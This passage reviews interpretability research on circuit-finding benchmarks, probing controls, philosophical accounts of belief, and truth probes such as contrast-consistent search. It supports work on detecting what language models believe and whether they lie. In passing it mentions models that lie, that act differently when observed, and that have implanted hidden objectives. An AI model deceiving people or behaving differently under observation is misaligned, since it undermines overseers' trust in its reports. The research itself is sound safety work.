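*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of comparison to trained language models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark has separate tracks for finding circuits and finding individual variables. Only one of its networks, which was trained with the InterpBench method to identify indirect objects, has a planted circuit. For the rest, *MIB* scores circuits by how well they reproduce the full model's behaviour.

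They measure this with a ratio called faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is how much higher a network scores the right answer than the answer to a contrasting prompt, N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it replaced, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with everything replaced. If the full model scores "Mary" 5 points higher, the circuit 4 points higher and the empty circuit 1 point higher, then f = (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75.

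A larger circuit usually reproduces more of the behaviour, so they compute f at sizes from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the resulting curve, and it is higher for methods that find the parts that help with the task. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out parts favouring the wrong answer can favour the right one more strongly than the full model does. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Its best value is zero, and it grows whether a circuit does better or worse than the full model.

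The table gives some of the results for indirect object identification. Exact edge patching replaces each connection's activations in turn and measures the effect. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, and integrated gradients improve the estimate by averaging over several steps.

| Method | AUROC on the planted circuit (higher is better) | Circuit-model distance on GPT-2 (lower is better) |
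|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, with activations from a contrasting prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across all the tasks and models, but the two columns rank the methods very differently. Exact edge patching came closest to GPT-2's behaviour, yet did worse than random scoring on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for its uneven results: it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and testing connections one at a time can miss what several do together. Attribution patching with average activations had the second-best AUROC but a poor distance. The columns come from different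 networks, and the left one from a single small network, so they don't prove that the two measures conflict, but they are a reason not to assume that a circuit which reproduces a model's behaviour is the circuit the model uses.

The second track tests whether a method can find a particular variable in the activations. The researchers write down an algorithm that the model might be using, then test the match by swapping activations between inputs. For 17 + 25, the algorithm adds the units, carries a one and gets 42. For 30 + 47, there is nothing to carry. If a method has found the part of the activations that holds the carried digit, copying that part from the second sum into the first should remove the carry and make the model answer 32. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that have the predicted effect.

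The best method was distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in the activations that make such swaps work. On one task, it had to change which continent the model assigned to a city without changing the city's other attributes. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, it succeeded on 75% of swaps averaged over layers and 85% at the best layer. Features from sparse autoencoders achieved 64% and 72%, no clear advantage over selecting from the raw numbers in the activations, which achieved 66% and 71%. Mueller and colleagues are not surprised by the winner, since only distributed alignment search uses the hypothesised algorithm to build its features.

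No method did well on the carried digit. The results for Gemma 2 were at chance, and distributed alignment search reached 54% on average in Llama 3.1. Mueller and colleagues say that these models may not contain a variable for the carried digit, since they might add in some other way, or may store it in a form that the methods cannot find. The designers of a compiled network would know which explanation was right, but here the algorithm is a hypothesis about the model, so a low score may mean that the tool failed or that the hypothesis is wrong.

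### A known board in an unknown vocabulary

A network trained on the board game Othello shows that knowing the facts about the world isn't the same as knowing a network's variables. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and discs change colour when the opponent surrounds them in a line. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves to predict legal next moves. They never showed it a board, but anyone can replay the moves to find out exactly what is on each square.

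They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly but more flexible, non-linear probes did well, which suggested that the network represented the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues later labelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move, and found that linear probes were highly accurate with these labels. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) still gives the network as an example of non-linear representation, though it points readers to Nanda's work.

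Both sets of labels, black/white and mine/yours, describe the board correctly. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them, but the translation reverses after every move, because a black disc is "mine" when black is about to play and "yours" when white is. A linear probe can't make this reversal, since it applies the same weights to every position. A non-linear probe can combine whose turn it is with whether a disc is "mine" or "yours", so its success at reading black and white may have depended on a translation that the probe itself performed.

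A belief probe can fail in the same way. Suppose a model represents whether the person it is talking to would accept a statement, and combines this with other information to decide what to say. A linear probe trained on true and false labels might then do badly even if the model has something like a belief, because the labels don't match the distinction the model represents. In Othello, researchers could try different labels and compare the results because they had a complete record of the board. They have no such record of what a model believes, so they would have to guess which labels to use.

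### Finding structure where there is none

A flexible enough tool can appear to find a variable in a network that doesn't contain it. Researchers test for this by running tools on cases where there is no such variable to find.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, which use random labels to check whether a probe is memorising. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. In their experiments on parts of speech, linear and non-linear probes had similar accuracy on the real task, but the non-linear probes did much better on the random labels, so their high accuracy on the real task was weaker evidence about the network.

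In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers whose weights were random numbers. These networks had learned nothing, but their features looked about as interpretable as those from trained models and scored similarly in automated tests. One likely reason is that the input text has its own structure, which survives when random weights transform it. For example, a feature that is active on legal vocabulary might reflect the words that legal texts share. Researchers who can interpret a feature therefore still need to find a difference between the trained network and a random one to show that the feature belongs to what the model has learned.

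*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found what looked like brain activity. The scanner measures thousands of places at once, so some will seem active by chance. With 10,000 places and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, about ten will. Neuroscientists can correct for the number of tests, but the paper argues that interpretability has a deeper problem, because for many common questions even a complete record of a network's computations would not single out one explanation. In statistical terms, the explanation is not identifiable. The paper therefore recommends treating interpretability claims as statistical and causal inferences, which need testing against alternatives.

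Causal interventions can match a network to an algorithm it can't carry out, even though they seem a stronger test than probes because they change what the network does. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they put no limit on how the algorithm's variables may correspond to the network's activations. The paper also reports tests on language models with random weights, which can't identify indirect objects. With a flexible enough correspondence, 100% of the activation swaps in these models had the effect that the algorithm predicted.

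For example, suppose a network takes three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and reports whether an odd number of them are 1. Its first layer only copies the inputs. A researcher claims that this layer computes whether a and b differ, and that the network then combines the result with c. To test this, she describes the layer by whether a and b differ, the value of b, and the value of c. This description loses no information, because the first two quantities determine a.

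She starts with a base input where only a is on, so the network outputs 1 because an odd number of inputs are on. She then copies in the value of "a and b are the same" from an input where it is true, and leaves b and c alone. Since b is off, a must now be off too under her algorithm, so the output should be 0, and it is. Every other swap also gives the output she expects. But a second researcher, who claims that the layer computes whether b and c differ, can pass the same test, even though the layer computes neither.

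A rule that variables must correspond to directions would block both claims, because no weighted sum of a and b shows whether they differ. That is why most interpretability work assumes linear representations. However, a linear method would miss anything a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes small recurrent networks that use non-linear representations to repeat sequences of symbols, but states that no such case was known for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the linear rule there is no principled way to balance the simplicity of a correspondence against its accuracy.

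This problem also affects Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used it. On the task about cities, one team added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search and raised its average score for the country variable in Llama 3.1 from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues call the gain significant but warn that such methods may find features that are not in the model, and ask for more controls. An obvious control would be to run the same method on a network with random weights. If it scored almost as well there, we could learn little about Llama from the extra 12 points.

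The range of inputs also limits what a successful swap shows. Mueller and colleagues note that the contrasting prompt largely defines the task. If that prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model chooses "Mary" over a random name, not how it chooses between "Mary" and "John". This limit applies even to a planted circuit. Gupta and colleagues' training keeps the spare components from affecting the output, but only on the kinds of input it covers. To claim that a variable plays the same role on other inputs, researchers have to run swaps on those inputs or have a reason to think that the same mechanism operates there.

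### From known variables to belief

Suppose a programmer compiles a network that plans routes through a town. It contains a variable called "believes the bridge is closed", which becomes 1 when the input includes a notice from the council and makes the network choose another route. A tool that finds this variable has passed a fair test, but it would also have passed if the programmer had called the variable "bridge flag", so the result doesn't show that the tool can detect beliefs.

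On some accounts of belief, the variable counts as one because it stores information and guides what the network does. On others, a belief must also connect with many other beliefs and respond to different kinds of evidence, which a single switch doesn't do. People who disagree about this can agree on every measurement of the tool's accuracy, so testing a tool against planted ground truth can show whether it finds a state with a certain role, but not whether that role amounts to belief.

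Success with the bridge variable also doesn't show that the tool would find a belief in a language model, even if everyone agreed on a definition of belief. The programmer put the variable in one place and gave it one function. A language model's counterpart might be spread over many layers or change with the wording of the question. The benchmark for language models also leaves out some of the cases that matter most for belief, because Mueller and colleagues discard examples where the model gives the wrong output before any swap. This makes sense when the aim is to explain how a model gets things right, but a belief detector is most useful when a model is mistaken or says something it doesn't believe.

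Anyone who builds such a benchmark also has to choose between realism and certainty. Designers can't be sure that a network learned the expected algorithm through ordinary training, but if they force the algorithm on it, the network or the algorithm may be unlike anything in a real model. Implanting beliefs or hidden objectives in full-sized language models is more realistic but leaves more doubt about what the training has produced. A higher score on a planted circuit therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a method has become better at interpreting real models, because it may have improved by exploiting the way the designers made the network.

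These benchmarks can still expose a bad tool without any dispute about the labels. The route planner could have one variable for whether the text mentions that the bridge is closed and another for whether the planner treats it as closed. Adding a story in which a character says the bridge is closed should change only the first variable. If a tool meant to read the second variable also changes its reading, it fails to distinguish the two. This is Campbell and Fiske's test of discriminant validity, with an exact answer for every case.

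If a tool fails this test, its developer needs a good reason to discount the failure before anyone uses the tool to tell whether a language model believes a statement or has merely read it. The small gradients in Gupta and colleagues' networks could be such a reason. The developer can check this kind of explanation by planting the same two variables with a different training method and running the tool again.

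## What would count as a belief in a language model

Whether the route planner's bridge variable is a belief depends on what beliefs are. Philosophers have several accounts of belief, and each implies a different way of labelling test cases.

According to representationalism, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, a system believes that a bridge is closed if it has an internal state that represents the bridge as closed and plays the right role in how the system works. To test for such a belief, researchers have to find the state and check what it does, for instance by changing it and seeing whether the system picks another route.

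According to dispositionalism, a system believes that a bridge is closed if it is disposed to behave as though the bridge were closed, regardless of its internal workings. We can test for this belief by putting the system in many situations where it matters whether the bridge is closed and recording what the system does.

Interpretationism, whose best-known version is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, also starts from behaviour but asks what explains it. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means predicting what it will do by supposing that it pursues its desires in the light of its beliefs. The system has those beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and attributing them explains a wide range of that behaviour better than any simpler description does. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, this view attributes beliefs and desires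 together. The system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals.

### A help desk made of stored replies

Suppose a council runs an automated help desk with 400 questions, each with a stored reply. The program matches what someone types to one of the questions and sends the stored reply. One reply says that Mill Bridge is closed, and twelve others give routes that avoid it.

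A representationalist would say that the help desk has no belief about the bridge, because the thirteen replies are separate. If someone changes "closed" to "open" in the first reply, the other twelve still send drivers on a detour. The replies do carry information about the bridge, but on this view that is not enough for belief, since the snow also carried information about the wolf without having any beliefs.

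A dispositionalist could say that the help desk program has the belief, since it responds to every question it can handle as a believer would, though a stricter dispositionalist might require a wider range of behaviour. An interpretationist would probably disagree, because we can already explain everything the program does by saying that it sends stored replies.

Now suppose the table has a sensible reply for every conversation anyone could have with it in an hour. No real computer could store such a table, but if one existed, the help desk would suggest another road to a driver whose van was too tall for the tunnel, and would change its advice if told that the bridge had reopened. The easiest way to predict its replies would be to suppose that it wants drivers to arrive and believes the bridge is closed. The interpretationist now has a good reason to say that it has this belief, but the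 representationalist doesn't, because the table still stores each reply separately.

The table below gives these verdicts and those for the compiled route planner, assuming that all three sides accept the planner's bridge variable as a belief.

| | Help desk with 400 replies | Help desk with a reply for every conversation | Compiled route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Representationalism** | No belief | No belief | Belief |
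| **Dispositionalism** | Belief | Belief | Belief |
| **Interpretationism** | No belief | Belief | Belief |

A tool that reports a belief only in the route planner is right in all three cases by the representationalist's labels, in two by the interpretationist's and in one by the dispositionalist's.

Real networks can also work somewhat like lookup tables. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a small network that learned modular addition. Early in training, it got every sum in its training data right but did badly on new ones, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Later it learned a general method, which amounts to placing the numbers on a circle and adding them there, but its answers to the training sums stayed the same. Goldstein and Levinstein note that memorised answers could still count as representations if carrying information is enough, but perhaps not if representation requires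 something like reasoning. So even two representationalists might label the early network differently.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. There is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, but a false belief that you are is defective. When developers train a model only to predict text, its internal states are supposed to help with prediction, so a false representation that helps is not defective. By this argument, such a model has no beliefs even if it represents the world. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for its states, and so turn them into beliefs. Because the standard depends on how the model was trained, no one could check this requirement by inspecting the network's current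 state.

On this view, two networks with identical weights could deserve different labels because their training differed. A probe would give the same readings for both, so labellers would have to consult the training records.

### Four conditions on a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the model for a practical reason, though they accept that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering a dollar if one of them happens and letting the person choose which. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can see and change every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that tags statements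 as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and that the model uses along with other information to produce its output.

They propose four conditions for such a state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. To see how each might work as a test, let b(s) be a probe's reading, from 0 to 1, for a statement s.

Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right about settled facts the model ought to know. For degrees of belief, the recommended measure is a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score only when they report their real confidence. One example is the Brier score, the average of (b(s) − t)², where b(s) is the probe's reading for statement s, and t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and a probe that always reads 0.5 scores 0.25. Someone who is 70% confident can expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² =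 0.21 for saying 0.7, but 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

Testing for belief by testing for truth still allows for models to be mistaken. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the problem to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, but allows that the speaker may be wrong about harder ones, such as monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of true, but reasonableness is harder to test and explains less of a model's success.

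A probe can be accurate on its test set and still fail on coherence. It might give 0.95 to "Lyon is in France" and 0.90 to "Lyon is not in France", and nobody would notice if the test set had no negations, a fault that Herrmann and Levinstein found in earlier work on truth probes. Coherent readings roughly obey the rules of probability:

- b(s) + b(not s) = 1.
- b(A and B) is no higher than b(A) or b(B).
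- Statements with the same meaning, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", get the same reading.

Researchers can test whether a probe's readings are coherent without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Testing only negation is too weak, because a probe that gives 0.5 to everything would pass. It would fail on "A or not A", which should get 1. Even coherent readings may be inaccurate. If a probe tracks what is true in a novel where Lyon is in Italy, it might give 0.02 to "Lyon is in France" and 0.98 to its negation.

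Uniformity means that the same way of reading the state works for every subject. Researchers can train a probe on statements about cities and, without retraining it, test it on numbers and plants. The probe might succeed on all of them, but the direction it reads would still fail the condition of use if changing that direction doesn't change what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity mainly because it makes a state useful to researchers. A model that recorded truth differently for each topic would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers wouldn't know where to look for its beliefs about a new topic. Better methods could make the condition easier to meet. For example, the truth of complex sentences may show up at later layers than the truth of simple ones, and a method that selected the right layer for each sentence could treat both alike.

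Use means that the model relies on the state as it would rely on a belief. In one of their examples, a model has to choose whether someone going out in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should become less likely to recommend the umbrella. They could measure how much the probability of that answer falls and compare this with the effect of random pushes of the same size. A state can pass this test without being uniform, for instance if the model uses one direction for facts about the weather and another for arithmetic.

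The condition of use is hard to test fully because beliefs affect behaviour only in combination with goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but the same change in belief could have opposite effects on what they say.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four conditions as matters of degree. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, yet talking about them still helps to explain what people do. In general, the better a state meets the conditions, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. But Herrmann and Levinstein don't say how well a state must meet the conditions to count as a belief, or how to weigh one condition against another. Suppose one state has an excellent Brier score of 0.05 but hardly affects the model's answers, while another has a worse score of 0.15 but affects them a lot. Anyone who needs yes-or-no labels for a benchmark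 has to decide which of these states, if any, count as beliefs.

The accuracy test also can't cover the statements that developers most want to ask about. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude disputed claims and predictions, such as whether string theory is correct, because nobody has the answers to check against. To trust a probe on string theory, researchers have to assume that it works there as it does on cities and plants. They could still check coherence and use without knowing the truth, but a state that represents what most physicists accept, rather than what the model believes, might pass both checks too.

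### Logging a system's attitudes

The umbrella example shows that beliefs alone don't explain what a system does, since the model also has to aim at keeping someone dry. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes explaining AI systems in terms of all their propositional attitudes, including goals, intentions, suppositions and degrees of confidence. This takes more than a list of active concepts, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also takes more than identifying the proposition, because, as with the house on fire, the system might believe it, suppose it or want it to be true.

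Chalmers sets the challenge of thought logging, in which a second system would take full details of an AI system's computations, and any relevant facts about its environment, and produce a running list of the first system's attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A fuller log would also show which attitudes were the reasons for others and which mechanisms produced them.

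No log of a system's beliefs could be complete, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording only the judgements active at a given time, which a neural network would hold in its activations, and leaving out the standing beliefs in its weights. Another option is to record only the most important attitudes.

A more serious obstacle is that there is no complete theory of what gives a state its content. Most existing theories rely on information (what a state correlates with) or use (what it leads to). Chalmers thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for those but often leaves several interpretations open. The chess log has this problem, because a program would make the same move if it wanted to lose and judged that moving the queen to f8 would achieve that.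 Its choices in other positions would help separate the two interpretations, but only if its goal stayed the same.

Probing requires labelled examples and usually a new probe for each proposition. Feng and colleagues used separate probes for names and countries, and another for whether the model links the two. This let them read off a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy" without training a probe on it, but only for kinds of statement they had prepared for. It also isn't clear how to train probes for goals, because researchers don't have independent information about the right answers.

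Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance, but they are better at finding concepts than at showing how concepts combine. Some models write out their reasoning in sentences, but this reasoning often misdescribes how they reached an answer and leaves a lot out.

Editing a model's stored facts also gives uneven results. Researchers changed a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when they gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers takes this as a sign that the method had not found a robust representation of the fact. A log that simply recorded the belief that the tower is in Rome would be misleading in such cases.

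Some critics say that AI systems can't believe anything because they have no minds. Chalmers replies that researchers can use generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. He thinks that there are several notions close to belief and that disputes about which one is really belief are partly verbal. A benchmark's designers could therefore choose a notion, define it and label their cases accordingly. The route planner's bridge variable might then count as a belief by definition. But a tool that passed the benchmark would be validated only for that notion, and anyone who wanted to know what a model believes in a richer sense would need a reason to think that the two kinds of belief occur together.

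### Whether models have the right states

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world because they satisfy five conditions drawn from different philosophical theories. The conditions are that a model's internal states carry information about the world, affect the model's behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and come from a process of selection.

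Goldstein and Levinstein take some of their evidence from the network trained on Othello. The original non-linear probes read its board with an error rate of 1.7%, and when the researchers edited the activations for a square, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. The researchers also left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the network played just as well in those games as in the rest. As evidence of structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite tests in which GPT-3 described where a 1 lay in a grid of 0s. After seeing only examples to the north and east, it could also answer correctly for the south and west. As evidence of selection, they say that training keeps the weights that reduce errors, much as evolution keeps useful traits.

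They also report that the Othello network may choose its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones, which would make it look less like a reasoner. The conditions for belief also come in degrees, and a robot vacuum cleaner might partly satisfy some of them.

Nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for these in language models inconclusive. In a game where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, an early version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously played the other role. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, since they divide a task into steps, run tests and try again when a plan fails. But users set these agents' goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein add that the agents begin each session without memories of earlier ones. The agents' behaviour may also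 come from a mix of training and instructions that doesn't give them a coherent set of desires.

They think the most serious threat is that models' answers change with the wording of the prompt. They offer two possible responses. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The other is that a single agent has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes.

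These responses lead to different labels. Suppose a model tells one user that a vitamin supplement works and another that it doesn't. Both answers could be sincere if each conversation has its own agent, but if a single agent with stable beliefs gave both, at least one is insincere, and a deception benchmark should perhaps count it as a lie. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how stable models are. They expect the question of belief to be easier for representationalists to settle than for interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals but only limited behaviour to interpret.

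### Belief, acceptance and context

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that access to the internals will settle the question. They object to the usual method, which is to list what beliefs do and then look for an internal state that does those things. Their main example is the four conditions, which they argue cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A builder who thinks a job will cost £90,000 might accept a figure of £110,000 when budgeting, to avoid running out of money. Acceptances affect behaviour, can occur in many domains, have to be fairly coherent and are often true, so a state of acceptance could do well on all four conditions.

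According to Friedman and Duede, philosophers tell the two apart by how they vary. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while acceptances also depend on what is at stake. Suppose a language model plans journeys, and a probe reads how far it takes the bridge to be closed. The model has either heard an anonymous rumour or read a notice from the council, and it is planning either a Sunday drive or an ambulance's route. These are invented readings for a model that is cautious when lives are at stake:

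| | Rumour, Sunday drive | Rumour, ambulance | Notice, Sunday drive | Notice, ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **If the probe reads belief** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **If the probe reads acceptance** | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A team that tested the probe only on Sunday drives would get the same results either way. Friedman and Duede think existing probes are too coarse to make this distinction, and that designing a dataset that would let a probe make it is a research project in itself.

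The test gets harder if belief itself can vary with context. Some philosophers think people's beliefs are fragmented, so different situations bring out different ones. Someone might be able to type a PIN at a cash machine but not recall it when a friend asks. If models' beliefs are also fragmented, a change in the probe's reading between contexts doesn't show that the probe is measuring acceptance rather than belief. The team would need more cases where the context changes but the evidence and the stakes don't.

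Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should begin with behaviour in a wide range of settings. They take this idea from a critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Krakauer and colleagues also give the example of electric fish, which sense their surroundings through an electric field. Researchers had studied the fish with signals that covered the whole body. They realised that prey produce narrower signals only after observing how the fish catch prey. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

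For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools and amount of earlier conversation. They want severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the property in question. In one of their examples, a 2025 experiment, Geng and colleagues asked models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. The models then debated the subject or read about it, and when Geng and colleagues repeated the questions and choices, both the stated views and the choices had shifted.

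Friedman and Duede point out that this matters for safety whether or not the models have beliefs. But the experiment can't show whether the models had changed their beliefs or were going along with what they had read, since either could produce the same answers and choices. Friedman and Duede may accept this limit, because they think many practical questions don't require an answer about mental states. They also concede that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, and that a model may act differently when it detects an observer.

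The best reply is that researchers can vary the context and read the activations as well as observe behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that behaviour alone often doesn't settle what a model believes. A model that believes the rumour that the bridge is closed will send the ambulance by another road, and so will a model that doubts the rumour but is being cautious. Asking a model what it believes might not help if training has taught it to give a particular kind of answer. The cautious model may have one internal state for how likely the bridge is to be closed and another for what the plan assumes. If so, changing the plan's assumption should alter the route but not the estimate. Researchers can also restart a model from exactly the same state and change only the stakes, which a psychologist can't do with a person.

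Friedman and Duede could accept much of this, because they want to combine internal methods with behavioural tests. Their objection still counts against any probe that researchers have tested in only one kind of setting. It also points to a gap in the four conditions, since Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, saying only that it may be reasonable to expect some coherence within a conversation.

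A team could fill the gap by requiring that a probe's readings rise with the evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change. But someone who thinks that beliefs are fragmented might reject the requirement about stakes, and count a reading of 0.9 for the rumour and the ambulance as a correct measurement of what the model believes in that situation.

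## What truth probes turned out to detect

Researchers train a truth probe to separate true statements from false ones, hoping it will find the state in which a model records what it takes to be true. They call the direction that a linear probe finds a truth direction. In 2023, Herrmann and Levinstein showed that one truth probe, which seemed to detect a model's beliefs, was probably detecting something else. Their argument used a simple consequence of coherence, one of the four conditions they set for a belief-like state in 2024.

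### Held-out topics and the word "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They built most of the statements from tables. For example, the row for hydrogen gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and replacing the number with one from another row makes it false. They ran each statement through a language model, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a small non-linear classifier on those activations to predict whether the statement was true.

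Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, which is stricter than the usual test on a random share of the statements. A classifier that had only learned which cities are in which countries would be no use for statements about animals, so they argued that the classifier had to extract the model's internal belief to do well. Its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. One of the models, OPT-6.7B, was right only about 54% of the time when they showed it a few labelled examples and asked it to judge the statements itself, so its activations seemed to contain a judgement that was missing from its answers.

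Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and got similar results. Then they negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and reversed the labels. These are their results for the fourth-last layer:

| Test statements and training data | Scientific facts | Companies |
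|---|---|---|
| Original statements, after training on other topics | 82% | 77% |
| Negated statements, after training without negations | 37% | 46% |
| Negated statements, after training on all the originals and on negations from the other topic in this table | 57% | 63% |

Across the three layers Levinstein and Herrmann tried, five of the six probes trained without negations did worse on negated statements than guessing, which would score about 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get only about 18% of the negated facts right, because it would be wrong wherever it had been right about the original. The actual figure of 37% suggests that negation affected the probe's output, but not in the way it should affect a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in other statements.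 Testing on a new topic could not expose this, because nearly all the statements on every topic were affirmative.

They list other properties that would have passed the original test, including "true and easily verified online", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "true and commonly believed". With the French probe, researchers could expose such a confusion by adding new sentences. This is harder with a truth probe, because researchers need statements they can confidently label as true or false, and for most of those, textbook claims and public belief match the facts.

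### Searching for consistency without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to avoid labels altogether. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features in a model share, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction with that structure:

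1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write each one twice, once followed by "Yes" (x+) and once by "No" (x−).
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Normalise the activations. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Without this step, the probe could simply detect which word came last.
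4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, written p(x+) or p(x−), and adjust it to make the loss below as small as possible on average.
5. To answer a question, average p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). One side of 0.5 means yes and the other means no.

The loss for each question is

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is zero when the two readings add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by reading 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises the smaller reading. Readings of 0.9 and 0.2 give (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. Readings of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, while 1 and 0 give zero, the best possible score. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the second term pushes readings towards 0 or 1 however confident the model is, so CCS could at best show which statements a model accepts,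 not how sure it is of them.

The loss also doesn't determine which side of 0.5 means yes. Burns and colleagues tried both readings in each test and kept the better result, so the lowest possible accuracy was 50%. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after an adjustment for their tendency to favour one answer, and a probe trained with labels was 83.7% accurate.

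Another experiment looked more like evidence about belief. Burns and colleagues began each prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, hoping that the models would imitate the errors. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. We would expect this if CCS detected what the model believed and the prompt changed only its answers. However, the prompt did not mislead most of the other models, so CCS had little difference between their answers and their beliefs to reveal.

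### Any yes-or-no feature can reach zero loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss cannot pick out knowledge. Let h be any rule, however arbitrary, that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. Suppose a probe outputs h when the question ends in "Yes" and 1 − h when it ends in "No". The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0. The second term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is always 0.

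Suppose the rule is to toss a coin for each of four questions and assign 1 for heads and 0 for tails:

| Question | Correct answer | Coin | p(x+) | p(x−) | First term | Second term |
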